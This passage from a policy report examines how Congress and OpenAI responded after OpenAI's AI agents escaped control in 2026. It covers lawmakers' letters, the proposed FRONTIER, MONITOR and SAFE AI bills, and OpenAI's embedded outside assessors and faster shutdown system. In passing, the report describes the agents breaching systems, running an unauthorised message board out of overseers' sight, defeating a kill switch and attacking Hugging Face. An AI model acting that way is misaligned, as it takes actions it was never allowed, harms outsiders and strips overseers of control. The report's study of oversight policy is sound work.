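If this account is right, it weakens OpenAI's defence that the people who saw the signs misread them, because these employees had apparently told executives about the danger. The account also suggests that OpenAI could answer Congress at length and still leave out something very important, though lawmakers may not have asked about it directly.

They also asked about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the breach. OpenAI's explanation was that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information, and it denied firing anyone for speaking up about safety. The researchers said they never shared confidential information outside the company.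 An outsider can't tell who is right, but Congress had good reason to ask whether employees could still speak up safely, because it had learned about the earlier warnings from a newspaper and not from OpenAI.

The lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to keep its September pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause had ended on 1 October, four weeks before they wrote. The twenty lawmakers were following the company closely but seem not to have known that the pause was over.

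They asked for answers by 13 November. Again, it is not clear whether they got them.

### The attempts to pass a law in September

In early September the best chance of a quick law seemed to be a bill that had not yet been introduced. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce it as early as the following week. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. According to IAPP, people who knew about the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive, and that no other AI safety bill had a realistic chance before the November elections.

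On 15 September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed the leaders of Congress for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill would have the Energy Department test and approve advanced models before release.

The Energy Department would have to judge the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call, these include loss of control over an AI system, a foreign adversary using one as a weapon, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The department's laboratories have long experience with dangerous technology, but they cannot test how a model will affect the labour market.

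Solender reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled the House would do nothing about AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the elections. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for passing a law before the elections was "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate that day to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would require AI companies to have a kill switch that the companies, not the government, would control. Kennedy thought this was the only measure that could pass soon. He said a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the "lame duck" weeks between the elections and the new Congress.

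Bernie Sanders had scheduled his briefing for senators on the same day. The planned speakers included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach for METR. Cotra had seen evidence that no senator had, but Sanders planned to close the briefing to the public.

Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. This is some of the best evidence for Mother Jones's view of Congress, because many members had written and approved bills that the House had still not voted on.

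The Senate talks also slowed. On 9 October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described Thune and Klobuchar's bill as a "long way" from a deal. By then Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". That was a real shift by an important chairman, but requiring a kill switch would not have been enough, because OpenAI's own had failed in the September escape.

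### The three bills on the table in December

By 4 December the proposals had become much stronger, but none was law. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on advanced AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much they would require of companies.

The FRONTIER Act, from Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least demanding bill. It would have independent organisations check the models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the original version with Trahan. He had not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking.

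Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This bill also relies on independent organisations to do the testing. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act, from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. They published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and then a discussion draft, a text for comment that is not yet a formal bill. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. The government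 could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban AI research done entirely by AI.

The breach happened during internal testing, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage. The approval requirements in the MONITOR Act and in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill apply only when a company releases a model, so they would probably not have stopped the breach. Evaluators working inside OpenAI under the SAFE AI Act might have noticed the agents' unauthorised message board in May, although OpenAI's staff saw it and did not stop the tests. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

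On 16 September, a coalition that included Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders its minimum terms for a federal law, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). It asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The SAFE AI Act seems to meet all three terms. The FRONTIER Act does not meet the first. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

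The SAFE AI Act's main weakness was its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which meant the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. The bill also had only one Republican backer, and it would need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

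### What OpenAI changed without a law

At the beginning of September, OpenAI still relied on people to stop a misbehaving agent. The Next Web (2026) reported that automated alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that by November a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 35 seconds excludes the time somebody takes to notice the problem and give the order. OpenAI also began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, which addresses the cause of the July breach more directly than a check before public release.

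In mid-November, OpenAI made the change that went furthest towards addressing senators' complaints. It announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026): METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit research group; and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The assessors can publish their findings independently, but each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

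This should improve on the investigation of the breach, for which METR and Redwood Research had six days at the company. Assessors who are already there might catch a problem before it becomes a break-in. But Blumenthal objected in September that OpenAI dictated the terms of that investigation, and the company still has a large say in what the new assessors study and some control over what they publish.

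Congress can claim some of the credit for OpenAI's agreement to embedded evaluations. At Hawley's hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, recommended that Congress require such evaluations while companies develop and use their models. About six weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a voluntary version with Apollo and METR, whose leaders had both testified at the hearing. OpenAI had been in dozens of meetings with lawmakers, so it would have known that outside assessment was a popular idea and that offering it might make a stricter law seem less necessary.

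But others were pushing in the same direction. On 29 September, AI executives had signed a White House commitment that called for "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding", so it was presumably not legally binding. By early December a White House task force had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. California had also just enacted a law under which organisations chosen by the state will assess the risks of advanced models, IAPP reported. We can't tell from the timing alone which of these mattered most to OpenAI.

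Congress probably had less to do with the technical changes. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had already publicly described its engineers' work on automatic shutdown systems when it told Casar and the California Democrat Doris Matsui about it. OpenAI had also lost control of its agents twice in three months and had to stop training its best models, which would have given it a strong reason to improve its monitoring even without a senator's letter.

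OpenAI did not visibly provide some of what members of Congress asked for. Casar asked for the agents' logs in August, and in October he and his colleagues asked for a promise not to fire staff who share safety information. A law could require both. The assessors' access depends on agreements that OpenAI chose to make, and no federal law requires the company to renew them.
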